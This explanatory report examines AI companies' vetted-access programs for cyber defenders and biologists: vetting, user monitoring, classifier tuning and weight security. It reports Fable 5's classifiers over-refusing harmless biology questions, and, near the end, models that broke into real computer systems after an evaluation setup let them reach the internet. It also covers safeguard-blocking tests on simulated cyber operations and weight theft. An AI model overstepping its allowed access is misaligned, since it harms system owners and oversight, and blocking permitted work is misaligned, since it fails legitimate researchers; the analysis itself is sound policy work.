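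Most of the reported results come from the companies too. The easiest result to check is a pair of flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Together they let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which fixed the main flaw and assigned it the public identifier CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI also claims to have found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system, but it hasn't named the system, so outsiders can't yet check the count.

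OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. Mozilla began adding fixes soon after receiving the reports. Bot Mutiny cites another outlet's report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in a security advisory, but did not check the advisory.

OpenAI says the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system. These aren't counts of new vulnerabilities, since a model can reproduce a flaw without having discovered it. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is an older public model, the comparison also doesn't show how many exploits Astra would have written. The Vanguard USA relays a report that owners had patched all the vulnerabilities OpenAI described, but ETV Bharat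 reports that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings with proposed patches and that work on other fixes was continuing. The search cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA, or about $700 for each vulnerability reproduced.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. These were already public, so the model's training data could have included some of them. A statement from Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead is more informative about real work. He said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery results in scans of Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Grinstead works closely with Anthropic. He was also comparing two restricted models, so his statement doesn't show how much worse the public version would have done.

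Defenders have also fixed many vulnerabilities with models that need no special access. In June, CyberScoop reported that users of Claude Security had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the tool running on the public Opus 4.8. OpenAI said in April that Codex Security, its code-scanning tool, had contributed to fixing over 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. Both figures count repairs, which are harder to speed up than searches because someone has to review each patch and install it without breaking anything. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations that says defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

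## Access programs for biologists and biodefense

OpenAI and Anthropic have been slower to open their models to biologists than to cyber defenders. Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its program for cyber defenders, in April 2026. By late August, it had only just enrolled the first participants in its biology program. OpenAI started its biology program earlier but still blocks some biological questions from the institutions it admits.

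### OpenAI's Special Access Program

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it was the first model the company treated as highly capable in biology, and it came with stronger safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that such safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing legitimate work and offers selected institutions a less restricted version of the company's services.

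To apply, an institution must have an existing service agreement with OpenAI and request an application from its account representative. OpenAI then considers the institution's biosafety, security and intended use. Admitted institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block answers "associated with weaponization or other acute risks", and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

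This does not make clear where OpenAI draws the line. The bird-flu question is dual-use, but OpenAI could reasonably call the answer an acute risk. A vaccine researcher would have to apply for access and ask the question to find out.

### GPT-Rosalind

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, which it describes as a frontier reasoning model built for life sciences research. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Only vetted users can use GPT-Rosalind, so it looks more like the specialist model in the two-version proposal than the Special Access Program does.

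Whether GPT-Rosalind is an unfiltered version of a public model depends on how it was trained, which OpenAI's biodefense announcement doesn't describe. OpenAI doesn't say there whether it started from a public model, what biological material it added, or whether any of that material was missing from the public model's training data. Without that last detail, outsiders can't tell whether the public model lacks something that GPT-Rosalind learned.

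ChatGPT agent suggests that the gap in knowledge between GPT-Rosalind and OpenAI's public models is limited. OpenAI already had to treat ChatGPT agent, a general model, as highly capable in biology in 2025, so its later general models probably know a good deal of biology too. If so, GPT-Rosalind would resemble GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist version of a model that was already strong in the subject. This is a guess, and OpenAI could test it by giving the same virology questions to GPT-Rosalind and to a public model with its safeguards off.

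OpenAI's announcement also doesn't list what GPT-Rosalind's users may not ask, and refers only in general terms to safety, security and accountability controls. The best indication of those limits is the older program, where the ban on help with weapons applies even to admitted institutions.

### Rosalind Biodefense

In May, OpenAI began the Rosalind Biodefense program, which offers GPT-Rosalind to people who work on defences against outbreaks and biological attacks. OpenAI gives developers of defensive tools free use of the model through its API and some help launching their products. It also gives selected US and allied government agencies access for work such as early warning, diagnostics and outbreak planning.

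OpenAI named four early partners:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity screens orders for made-to-order DNA. It wants to use GPT-Rosalind to analyse the sequences and write detailed threat assessments.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is studying whether AI can help its scientists interpret complex data and choose better candidates for drugs and other countermeasures.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add the model to a protein-engineering platform, where it would speed up the screening of mutant enzymes for treatments and help characterise new biological threats.
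- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to produce vaccines faster, including for an Ebola outbreak that was under way at the time.

Fourth Eon has perhaps the clearest need for dual-use knowledge. It screens DNA by function, judging what a sequence would do. A screener that only compares orders with a list of known pathogens could miss a new design that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. A model that never learned what makes toxins and viruses harmful would probably be poor at spotting such a design. Fourth Eon could supply some of that knowledge with each request, but it would have to know which facts were relevant to a design nobody had seen before.

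Other projects need much less hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications for modelling how epidemics spread, monitoring for outbreaks and planning measures that don't rely on drugs. It also lists reviewing literature, combining datasets and communicating science. A filtered model that was good at mathematics and general biology could plausibly do much of this work. The number of biodefense partners therefore doesn't show how many defenders need hazardous knowledge, because some may mainly need a good model and funding to use it.

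It is also too early to judge the program by its results. In the announcement, Fourth Eon looked forward to testing the model, Livermore was examining how AI could help, and Johns Hopkins planned to integrate it. None of them reported that GPT-Rosalind had improved a screening system or found a treatment.

The program is open to qualified applicants worldwide, including universities, nonprofits and small companies. That could suit someone like the Lassa fever researcher in Nigeria better than the Special Access Program, which requires a service agreement. OpenAI prioritizes projects with a clear plan for sharing results. This makes sense for an epidemic model but is awkward for DNA screening, because a full description of what a screener catches would also help someone get an order past it.

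### Fable 5's biology fallbacks

Anthropic blocked far more biology in its best public model, Fable 5. When the model was released in June, its classifiers sent almost every biology question to the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the safeguards were tuned conservatively and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Fallbacks were rare across users in all fields, but a biologist could expect one in almost any session about her work.

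Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers quickly objected to the rerouting. Users said that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that the overblocking had become a running joke and quoted one observer's complaint that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

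Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, explains why the company had accepted so many mistakes. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's assessments found that it could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to cause harm. With a broad classifier, the company could release the model for programming and other uses while it worked on a narrower one. Waiting for the narrower one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

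Anthropic gives two examples of how closely medical research can resemble harmful work. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers exploit this resemblance to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

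### How Anthropic retrained the classifier

The classifier learns from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of written rules about which content to allow or block. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

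Anthropic describes biology requests as a spectrum from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use research in between, and its classifier blocks everything past a certain point. In June, Anthropic set that point so far towards the harmless end that the classifier also blocked a wide band of almost certainly innocent requests. The company calls this band a safety margin. Moving the point without retraining the classifier could have let dangerous requests through too. The new classifier is better at distinguishing dangerous requests from innocent ones, so Anthropic could narrow the margin.

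In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company expected the biggest improvement on questions about lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Doctors and nurses would also get more help with clinical work.

The 85% cut in fallbacks doesn't show how accurate the new classifier is, because Anthropic gave no figures for how many harmless requests it still flags or how many dual-use requests it misses. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on harmless requests and 100 on dual-use ones (invented figures). An 85% cut leaves 150. Those could be all 100 dual-use requests and 50 harmless ones, or they could be 80 dual-use requests and 70 harmless ones, in which case 20 dual-use requests now get through.

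The bird-flu question would have gone to the fallback model both before and after the update. The safeguards still blocked Fable 5 from answering requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, answered those requests instead. Better classifiers can help students and patients whose requests are blocked by accident, but Anthropic meant to block a virologist's requests.

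Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 was no stricter than Fable 5 after the August update, biology blocks have fallen by at least 91% since June for the same mix of requests. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Biologists who want more than the fallback have to go through Anthropic's vetted access. At first, this was limited to selected users. HLTH (2026) reported in June that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, was available to Glasswing participants and selected biology researchers. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August, presented results from Mythos and Opus models but acknowledged that the company's most capable model then blocked life science research tasks.

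Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to university and nonprofit laboratories, along with credits of up to $50,000 per project. But a subscription didn't lift the biology safeguards. A physicist with a subscription could use Fable for research, but a biologist or chemist was limited to the Opus models for professional work. Anthropic said it was developing a separate program with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, and that the first participants had enrolled.

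Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* in September that it had established the program. According to IntuitionLabs, it was still open only by invitation. By 9 November, when it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was inviting organisations engaged in beneficial biomedical research to apply and described the program as recently expanded.

The program now covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that Anthropic calls "more permissive for biology-related work". As in the cyber program, admission lets a virologist use knowledge that the public model also contains.

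How much the permission helps depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point gap suggests that the safeguards rarely matter for science in general, but it is weak evidence about virology, where they apply to most of the work.

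Protein design gives a better idea of what a biologist gains from each model. In a 24-hour test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. For this task, more permissive safeguards on Opus might help a laboratory almost as much as access to Mythos. The scores don't cover Opus 5.5 with its ordinary safeguards on, so they can't show what someone outside the program loses.

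Admitted users also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is preparing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program that already have zero-data-retention agreements can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists, which could deter a drug company that wants to discuss molecules it hasn't patented yet.

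### Work that stays closed to admitted biologists

Both companies allow vetted cyber defenders to do work that closely resembles an attack. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) describes the three levels that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had since October. Defence Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing. Specialised Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test the security of critical systems such as power grids and telecom networks. Anthropic and the US government review applicants for this level together.

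Anthropic tested the access levels on Opus 5.5 by running ten simulated cyber operations five times each. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defence Access, they blocked 46 of the 50 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, which is available to vetted penetration testers, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, about the same share as with no safeguards.

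The companies have described nothing comparable for biologists. OpenAI says its Special Access Program still blocks requests involving weaponisation and other acute risks. Anthropic calls its safeguards for admitted life scientists more permissive, which implies that some remain, but its short description doesn't list the subjects they cover. A virologist who needs help with a method for making a virus easier to grow can't tell from either description whether the model will answer if they have an approved account.

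Access programs have good reason to be stricter in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can let a penetration tester attack its network, or a copy that nobody depends on, and a successful attack usually leads to a report and a repair. No one can consent on behalf of everybody a virus might infect. An experiment that succeeds in making a virus spread better produces something dangerous, even if the scientist means well and the laboratory has approved it. Software companies can also sometimes issue a patch within days, while vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute.

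A scientific career does not prove good intentions. Anthropic recently disclosed that it had stopped multiple scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons, according to Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments*. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs. The people in these programs may well have genuine qualifications.

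If the companies won't give certain information even to vetted biologists, the case for filtering it out of every model is stronger. Defenders would lose no answers they now receive, and someone who stole the weights or found a jailbreak would get less. Marshall and colleagues propose something close to this for the narrowest of their three sets.

However, a model may use the same material for answers the companies allow. If Fourth Eon asks GPT-Rosalind whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, the model may rely on papers about how pathogens cause disease, even though it would refuse to turn those papers into instructions. Filtering out a protocol for growing a particular virus would probably do little harm to this screening, but it could become much worse without the research on why the virus is dangerous.

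## How users are vetted, and what vetting costs

Before a developer can offer an unfiltered model to virologists, it has to decide who counts as a virologist and which of them to trust. OpenAI and Anthropic already make similar decisions for less restricted versions of their models, and both have published much of what they require of applicants.

### Matching the check to the subject

Wybitul proposes that experts sort a field's knowledge into content categories by subject and risk, and that the developer choose a check for each one. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge. A user who wants protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR has to prove their identity, and one who asks about viral surface proteins needs a biosafety certificate. A classifier assigns the model's answer to a category, and the system looks up whether the user has passed the matching check.

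Existing rules are too coarse for deciding which material should require a strict check. Biosafety levels, for example, tell laboratories what precautions to take with a whole organism. Wybitul would break the work into parts, such as obtaining a pathogen, growing it and purifying it, and have experts judge how often each part is used for harmless and harmful purposes. The treaty banning chemical weapons is a precedent, because it controls some of the ingredients as well as the weapons. He acknowledges that every part of a harmful project may also be essential to harmless work. The developer would then have to put many ordinary researchers through a strict check or leave the material open.

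When the classifier is confident, the system refuses and tells the user which check would unlock the answer. When the classifier is unsure, the system could, instead of refusing, let the model write an answer but log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before sending it.

Wybitul estimates that a check on everything related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of conversations on the Free and Pro versions of Claude. He counted topics containing word fragments such as "cell", "neuro" and "protei", so the true figure is probably lower. But the burden would fall on a small group, since the check would interrupt more than a quarter of conversations about biology of any kind, which made up 2.98% of the total by a similar count.

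His scheme assumes that the system can assess each answer separately. With a filtered and an unfiltered model, the developer decides once, when it admits a user, which capabilities that user gets. If the unfiltered model covers all of virology, the developer can't approve someone for surface proteins alone without adding a classifier.

### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI's most detailed public requirements for biologists are in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form and contract for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. Unlike OpenAI's older Special Access Program, it is open to organisations without an existing service agreement. GPT-Rosalind has a separate form, *Request access*, and a staff member reviews each submission.

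When a vaccine laboratory applies for the general models, the person filling in the form has to show who they are, that they belong to the laboratory, and that they have authority to apply on its behalf. Authority matters because a genuine university researcher may have no right to sign a contract for the university. The laboratory then describes a research purpose, which has to fit the institution's mission. OpenAI can request more documents before it approves the application and throughout the period of access.

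The laboratory also has to vouch that it has a policy on misconduct and a way for staff to report it, perhaps anonymously. It needs basic controls on insider risk, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. It also has to name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the program. For the Special Access Program, OpenAI considers biosafety controls as well.

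Approval covers the uses the laboratory described, whereas Wybitul's scheme would approve a user for a subject. A reviewer can probably judge a purpose more easily, since a vaccine laboratory has an obvious reason to work on vaccines. But a classifier will have trouble enforcing approval by purpose, because a question about bird flu reads the same whether or not it belongs to the approved project.

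Once admitted, the laboratory must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also tell OpenAI about important changes to the information in its application. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, and the laboratory must cover third-party claims if someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms. The contract mentions an access period but gives no length or renewal schedule, and the laboratory's duty to keep its application accurate takes the place of a fresh review.

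Anthropic is more specific about evidence in its program for cyber defenders. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December 2026, has these requirements:

| Level | What the applicant provides | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Access | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
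| Red Team Access | Also stronger security controls, background checks and evidence of professional testing | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialised Access | Also proof of authority to test critical systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access blocks | Up to 25 | None |

A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit for a published vulnerability or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with neither can offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anyone who qualifies only for a lower level gets that level while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

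Biology has some comparable documents, but they are less useful for deciding who should get AI access. A biosafety certificate shows that someone has learned to handle pathogens safely. A computational biologist who never enters a laboratory may not have one, but could still need the unfiltered model more than a colleague who works in a laboratory.

### The cost of reviewing and waiting

Verifying a user's identity, the simplest check, has a one-off cost of under $2 according to Wybitul, although prices at the commercial service he cites start at $2. The check gives the developer a name to investigate after an incident and may deter some people with bad intentions from applying.

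A person has to judge whether an applicant's project makes sense. To illustrate with invented figures, if a reviewer spent an hour on each of 20,000 applications at $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $2 million and take 11 people about a year.

Neither company appears to have published what its reviews cost or what share of applicants it approves. OpenAI gives no processing time for its biology programs. Anthropic publishes target decision times for cyber defenders, which have changed with the program. In July, the target was two business days. After Anthropic added the higher levels, an October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* gave seven business days for a decision or a request for more information. By December, the target was back to two days for Defence Access, but high demand was pushing Red Team reviews past their two-week target. The targets don't show how long applicants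 actually waited.

Applicants also spend time preparing and waiting. From 15 December, even Defence Access requires a phishing-resistant login and bars long-lived API keys, the codes that let a program connect to the model. This makes stolen credentials less useful, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have to rebuild part of their setup to comply. Customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

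A three-week wait for approval matters little for a penetration test planned months ahead, but it is a serious problem for a security team facing attackers who are already using a new flaw, or for a laboratory in the first days of an outbreak. Approving likely responders in advance would avoid the delay, but they would have to apply before they had an urgent reason to.

### Legitimate users who never get in

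The developer can count the legitimate applicants it rejects only if it later learns that they were legitimate. Its approval rate also leaves out researchers who never apply because they believe they have no chance. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that researchers in small laboratories can't get enterprise access for administrative or funding reasons, and that many pay for a personal account instead. A user in another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, says trusted access was hard to get as an individual. These are isolated complaints and may misdescribe the current rules.

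Anthropic also lists reasons for refusal that have little to do with an applicant's honesty. For example, it considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users.

Wybitul argues that vetting can be a pure gain for legitimate users if the developer requires it only for answers the model would otherwise refuse to give. Users can complete the check or accept the refusal, as they do now. This holds when the public model already refuses, but a developer that starts filtering a public model may remove answers the model used to give freely. A vaccine researcher who fails the check is then worse off than before.

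### Two malicious applicants among 20,000

The trade-off between refusing honest people and admitting dangerous ones depends heavily on how rare the dangerous ones are. In an invented example, 20,000 people apply and two are malicious. The check stops 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of the others.

The developer refuses about 2,000 legitimate people. On average, it stops 1.8 of the two malicious applicants and admits 0.2, with a 19% chance of admitting at least one. Only about one in 1,100 of the people it refuses is malicious, so a refusal is almost no evidence that a person is malicious.

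Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a malicious user would do. The check pays for itself when

q × s × H > (1 − q) × f × C + c

where q is the share of applicants who are malicious, s is the share of those that the check stops, and f is the share of legitimate applicants it refuses. H is the average harm from admitting a malicious person, C is the loss from refusing a legitimate one, and c is the cost of a review. The table uses $10,000 for C and the earlier $100 for c.

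| Malicious applicants | Legitimate people refused | Malicious people admitted, on average | Legitimate refusals per malicious person stopped | Harm per malicious user at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 1,111 | $12.2 million |
| 20 | 1,998 | 2 | 111 | $1.2 million |
| 200 | 1,980 | 20 | 11 | $121,000 |

If a malicious hacker with access would do $1 million of damage on average, the check is worth having only in the last row. If a malicious biologist with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion outbreak, the average harm is $100 million, and the check is worth having in every row. In the first row, the check still misses 0.2 malicious biologists on average, which leaves $20 million of expected harm.

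A stricter check can be worse, even in biology. Suppose the developer could stop 99% of malicious applicants by refusing 30% of legitimate ones. With two malicious applicants, this would turn away another 4,000 legitimate people, at a cost of $40 million, and stop another 0.18 malicious ones on average. The stricter check would be worth it only if each malicious user would do more than about $220 million of harm.

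Allowing appeals reduces wrongful refusals but lets in more malicious applicants. If a second reviewer reverses 90% of the wrongful refusals but also admits 10% of the malicious applicants who appeal, and everyone refused appeals, the number of legitimate people refused falls from 2,000 to 200, while the average number of malicious people admitted rises from 0.2 to 0.38. Repeated applications have a similar effect. Someone with a 10% chance of admission each time would have a 41% chance of getting in after five independent attempts. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a reviewer can compare a new application with the old one. That comparison is important if a rule lets people reapply after a week.

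In practice, the developer doesn't know most of these numbers. It can estimate how often it wrongly refuses applicants by reviewing a sample of rejected applications more carefully. But to measure the share of malicious applicants it stops, it would have to hire people to apply under false pretences, because a malicious applicant who gets in looks like any other user until they misuse the model.

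### Evidence from DNA orders and pathogen laboratories

Researchers have run that kind of test on companies that make DNA to order, many of which screen both the sequence and the customer. In work published in 2024, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory work, and 36 of the companies shipped the order.

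That is a poor result, but some of the 36 companies may never have examined the customer closely, because a company may do so only after its software has flagged the sequence. If the software misses the sequence, the stricter check never happens. Wybitul's scheme has the same weakness, because a user needs a certificate only when the classifier recognises the category. A separate unfiltered model avoids this, since nobody can use it without passing the check.

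For over 20 years, the United States has vetted people who work with dangerous pathogens. Under a law passed in 2002, anyone with access to a listed pathogen or toxin has to pass a security risk assessment by the FBI. The applicant submits fingerprints, and the FBI looks for specific legal disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction. Approval lasts up to three years, after which the person has to be assessed again. The program covers a few hundred laboratories and other organisations.

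The FBI has refused well under 1% of the people it has assessed, far better for honest applicants than the 10% in the example. One reason is that it checks for facts on record and leaves others to judge the merits of the project. Laboratories also choose their staff before sending them to the FBI, so the applicants are already unusually well screened. An AI company that accepts applications from anyone online would probably see more doubtful cases.

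The FBI check finds nothing on someone with bad intentions and a clean record, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that the check is good at stopping malicious people.

### The insider problem

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent them. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. In 2011, a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

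If the FBI identified the right man, the attacker would have met most of the requirements on an AI company's form. His identity and employer were genuine, and his job was vaccine research. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his medical history should have kept him from holding a security clearance. An AI company is unlikely to get applicants' medical histories, and many scientists would refuse to provide them.

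US rules now require laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents to assess staff members' suitability before giving them access, and to keep assessing it afterwards. OpenAI's conditions for biologists take a similar approach on a smaller scale, since an employer and colleagues are better placed than a software company to notice that someone's behavior has changed. But the applicant only attests that it has such controls, so a laboratory with a neglected reporting channel can attest to the same thing as one with a good system.

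Approving whole organisations also admits many more people than the number of approvals suggests. If Anthropic approved 200 organisations for Red Team Access and each used all 75 places, 15,000 people would have access. If one in 10,000 were malicious, the program would include an average of 1.5 malicious users. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting places at that level to people on the team named in the application, and by requiring the organisation to attest to background checks. It also advises customers to give the higher levels of access only to staff who need them.

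A developer could limit the damage further by offering several capability profiles. A malicious virologist approved only for virology would get no help with hacking into a laboratory's systems, but could still misuse the model's help with virology, the subject they know best.

### Monitoring after admission

Monitoring can catch malicious users whose applications looked fine. In the example with two malicious applicants, catching 80% of the malicious users who were admitted before they did harm would cut the average number who succeed from 0.2 to 0.04. But if monitoring also wrongly flagged 1% of the 18,000 admitted users each month, reviewers would have to investigate 180 innocent people a month, even though probably none of the 18,000 is malicious.

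Catching a specialist is harder than catching a member of the public, because a vetted virologist's harmful questions may look much like a colleague's ordinary ones. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's calculation uses a 5% chance of spotting each harmful question, which gives monitors a 99.4% chance of catching someone who asks 100 of them. If the resemblance cut that 5% to 0.5%, the chance of catching the person would fall to 39%. The purpose stated on the application could help, because a reviewer can notice when a team approved for dengue vaccines starts asking about avian flu.

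To do this, the company has to keep records. Anthropic retains data for 30 days on Mythos models, and the Cyber Verification Program requires data retention on the other models it covers. By default, people also review the flags that the automated system raises. If the company later suspects a customer who is exempt from retention, it has fewer records to check.

Keeping exchanges for thirty days is enough to notice a burst of suspicious activity, but a patient person could spread a project over a year. Investigations can take even longer, and the FBI took nearly seven years to settle on a suspect in the anthrax case. Unless a company keeps flagged exchanges longer than the rest, it may know who had an account at the time of an attack but have no record of what they asked.

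Keeping logs longer worsens the conflict with confidential research. Drug companies have unpatented molecules to protect, and privacy law may limit what a hospital can share about its patients. A penetration tester's conversations can describe unrepaired flaws in a client's network, which makes the log worth stealing. Wybitul warns that his scheme, which ties real identities to sensitive requests, creates risks of surveillance and leaks. He suggests logging and auditing with privacy-preserving tools such as Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models without exposing individual conversations. Clio seems well suited to spotting trends, but to investigate a suspected insider, someone eventually has to read what that person wrote.

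Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's planned system for monitoring records in the customer's own storage, should satisfy many drug companies and banks. It could be weaker against an insider with administrative rights over that storage if the customer can alter or delete the records without Anthropic noticing.

Offering two models could reduce how much the developer has to log. A vaccine laboratory could use the filtered model under ordinary privacy terms for most of its work, including analyzing patient data and drafting unpublished papers. The developer would need strict log retention only for the unfiltered model. With a single model for everyone, any conversation might draw on the hazardous knowledge, so the developer has to keep logs of every conversation or trust a classifier to select which ones to keep.

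## Protecting the unfiltered weights from theft and leakage

Anyone who steals an unfiltered model's weights can use the model without vetting, logging or safeguard classifiers, because the developer runs all of these on its own servers. The stolen copy may still refuse some questions, but a little further training removes the refusals. The developer also can't disable the copy the way it can close a misused account in minutes.

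Running a stolen model is cheap compared with building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens with such a model cost less than half a cent. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to work that out from the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

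### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* gave developers and governments a shared vocabulary for discussing weight security. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level would probably stop.

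| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
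| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on an isolated network except when in use for customers, eight independent layers |

RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. SL2, for example, doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. A virology model secured at SL2 might withstand most outside hackers, but a disgruntled employee could steal its weights.

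The levels don't specify how much security a particular model needs. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres that would meet SL5.

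Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened its security against sophisticated non-state attackers and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. In RAND's terms, that is closest to SL3, with one measure from SL4. In July 2026, RAND applied the five levels to the know-how behind a model and wrote that measures at the lower levels resemble practices most frontier developers "might already be implementing". This is a guess about common practice, and confirming it would take an inspection. Even an inspector couldn't publish everything, because a company at SL4 is supposed to keep the details of its weight security secret.

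Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames poor operational security for incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. In three of them, Anthropic was running the models without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in the setup of a third party's test environment let the models reach the internet. No weights were stolen in these incidents, but a developer also has to send a specialist model to outside testers, who have to test the version with the fewest safeguards.

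### How a second model changes the risk

If a developer serves everyone with one unfiltered model, every server that runs it holds the hazardous knowledge. A popular model needs many copies, often in data centres owned by cloud companies. If the public model is filtered, a thief who steals its weights from one of those servers doesn't get most of the hazardous knowledge. The developer can concentrate its protection on the few servers that run the unfiltered model.

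The unfiltered version can also have protections that would interrupt service too much for a mass-market product. RAND says the need to keep a model online for customers is one of the main obstacles to isolating its weights. At SL5, RAND's highest security level, a company would leave a fault unrepaired rather than let an engineer connect an outside device to fix it. A chatbot with millions of users can't stay down for long, but most vaccine laboratories could probably tolerate an interruption if the developer warned them in advance.

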